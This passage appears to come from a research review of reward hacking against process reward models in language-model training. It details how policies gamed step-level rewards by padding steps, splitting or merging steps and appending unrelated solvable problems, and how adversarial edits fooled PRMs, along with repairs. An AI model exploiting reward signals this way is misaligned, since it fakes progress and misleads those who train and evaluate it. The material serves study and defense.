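On 107 grade-school problems, they found 44 such edits under the mean and one under the minimum. The largest gain under the mean was 0.294. On 82 harder problems from MATH-500, the counts were 41 and 19, but the largest gain was 0.232 under the mean and only 0.020 under the minimum. Several edits can come from one problem, so the counts overstate how widespread the weakness is. Under the mean, it affected 17% of the grade-school problems and 23% of the harder ones.

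The mean's weakness is dilution, which also affects averages over tokens. In a control experiment, all 47 successful edits added steps, and none of the edits that only corrupted the text succeeded.

Appending steps cannot raise the minimum step score, so the 19 edits that raised it on MATH-500 must have changed the existing text. Such a change can replace the lowest-scoring step with something the PRM scores higher. The size of the effect also depends on the PRM. With a model from the RLHFlow project, edits raised the reward under both rules, but by at most 0.005.

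The choice of rule also affects policy training. *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers* (2026) compared the mean and the minimum on medical exam questions with otherwise identical settings. Under the mean, the PRM reward climbed to nearly 1.0 while accuracy fell. The study attributes this failure to dilution and reports that the minimum prevented it. This is the most direct evidence that an aggregation rule can cause reward hacking, though it covers only one task and one family of rewards.

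### PRMs that write their judgments

Generative PRMs read the whole solution before judging it, so they can take into account when nothing follows a step. Cheng and colleagues suggest that they might prevent empty replies. Rahman and colleagues trained such PRMs on labels from another language model, using the majority verdict from 16 checks of each step. Their best version explains its judgment of each step, then gives a "Yes" or "No" for the whole solution.

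The simplest reward is 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No". Policies soon learned to follow a failed attempt with an unrelated problem they could solve. The PRMs gave these responses full reward within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy fell almost to zero. Step scores weren't necessary for this failure, because a verifier that gave only a final verdict also collapsed, at around training step 400.

A format rule stopped it by giving no reward to any response that didn't contain exactly one answer section and one boxed result, with nothing after the answer. Under this rule, a Qwen2.5-Math 7B policy averaged 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% when training used the reference answers.

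Adding step scores brought back the problems with counting steps. One version of the reward was

$$0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y$$

where $k$ of the $n$ steps are correct according to the PRM and $y$ is the final verdict. The policy began splitting simple arithmetic into many small steps. One problem that took it 19 steps early in training took 39 steps later.

Going from 18 correct steps out of 19 to 38 out of 39 raises the reward by only 0.011, but the policy trained with GRPO, which rescales rewards by their standard deviation within each group. If every response in a group gets the same verdict, and half are short and half are long, the short ones get an advantage of −1 and the long ones +1, however small the original difference was.

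Another version gave each correct step $1/K$ and each incorrect step $-1/K$, where $K$ is the number of steps. The policy then did the opposite and put whole solutions into a single step. Rahman and colleagues explain that a single correct step earns the full reward of 1, which would otherwise be divided among several steps.

That is only part of the explanation, since the rewards of $K$ correct steps still add up to 1. The method also subtracts the average step reward $\mu$ at every step and divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$. The opening step of a fully correct solution therefore gets

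$$\frac{1 - K\mu}{\sigma}$$

If most solutions have ten correct steps, $\mu$ is about 0.1. A ten-step solution then gets about zero, while a one-step solution gets $0.9/\sigma$. Cheng and colleagues found the same bias in their step-level baseline, which used a different kind of PRM.

*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) trains software agents with rules for individual steps that only subtract reward, for example when an agent repeats a command or takes a turn without acting. These rules can penalize extra steps but never reward them, so a separate reward for finishing the task has to keep the agent from doing too little.

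### Training PRMs on their own mistakes

Changing the rule that combines step scores can't help when the scores themselves are wrong. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) train a generator to turn correct steps into incorrect ones that the PRM accepts, while the PRM learns to detect them. Half of the PRM's training examples are correct steps, and the rest come from current and earlier versions of the generator. Early in training, the generator miscounted the odd faces of a die. Later it made subtler mistakes, such as taking a plain average of probabilities where the problem needed a weighted one.

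Juneja and colleagues report that the resulting PRM improved the accuracy of the models it guided by 3.4 points on average over the strongest trained baseline. An equally weighted average of the published benchmark results gives a gain of about 2.3 points. When the PRM was used as a training reward, a Gemma 3 12B policy reached 86.8% on MATH-500, compared with 83.0% with the baseline PRM and 80.0% with rewards for correct final answers. These results show that the PRM is a more useful reward, but the paper doesn't compare its rewards with accuracy over the course of training, so it doesn't show how well the PRM resists hacking.

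The PRM still accepted theorems applied where their conditions didn't hold, such as the alternating series test applied to a series that doesn't alternate, possibly because the generator rarely produces that kind of error. Some of the training labels are probably wrong, because generated steps are labeled automatically by comparing their wording, numbers and order of operations with a reference solution. Training two models against each other also takes more compute than using a fixed dataset.

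Shihab and Afrin tried a less demanding repair, briefly fine-tuning the Qwen PRM on edits that had fooled it. They then repeated the search on 54 held-out problems. It had succeeded on eight of these before the repair and succeeded on two to four afterwards, depending on the run. The largest gain fell from 0.333 to between 0.177 and 0.212, which is still more than half its original size. The PRM became better at ranking correct solutions above incorrect ones, but its scores became less accurate as probabilities.

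Shihab and Afrin's search method keeps the most damaging edit of each type to collect a diverse set, but randomly chosen edits repaired the PRM at least as well. All the edits used for the repair belonged to one family, so the results don't show whether the PRM became more robust to anything else. They also didn't train a policy on the repaired PRM.

They also prove that the share of known weaknesses fixed does not limit how severe the worst remaining one can be. In a simulation with 576 types of weakness, finding and repairing 96% of them left one that was 62% as severe as the original worst.
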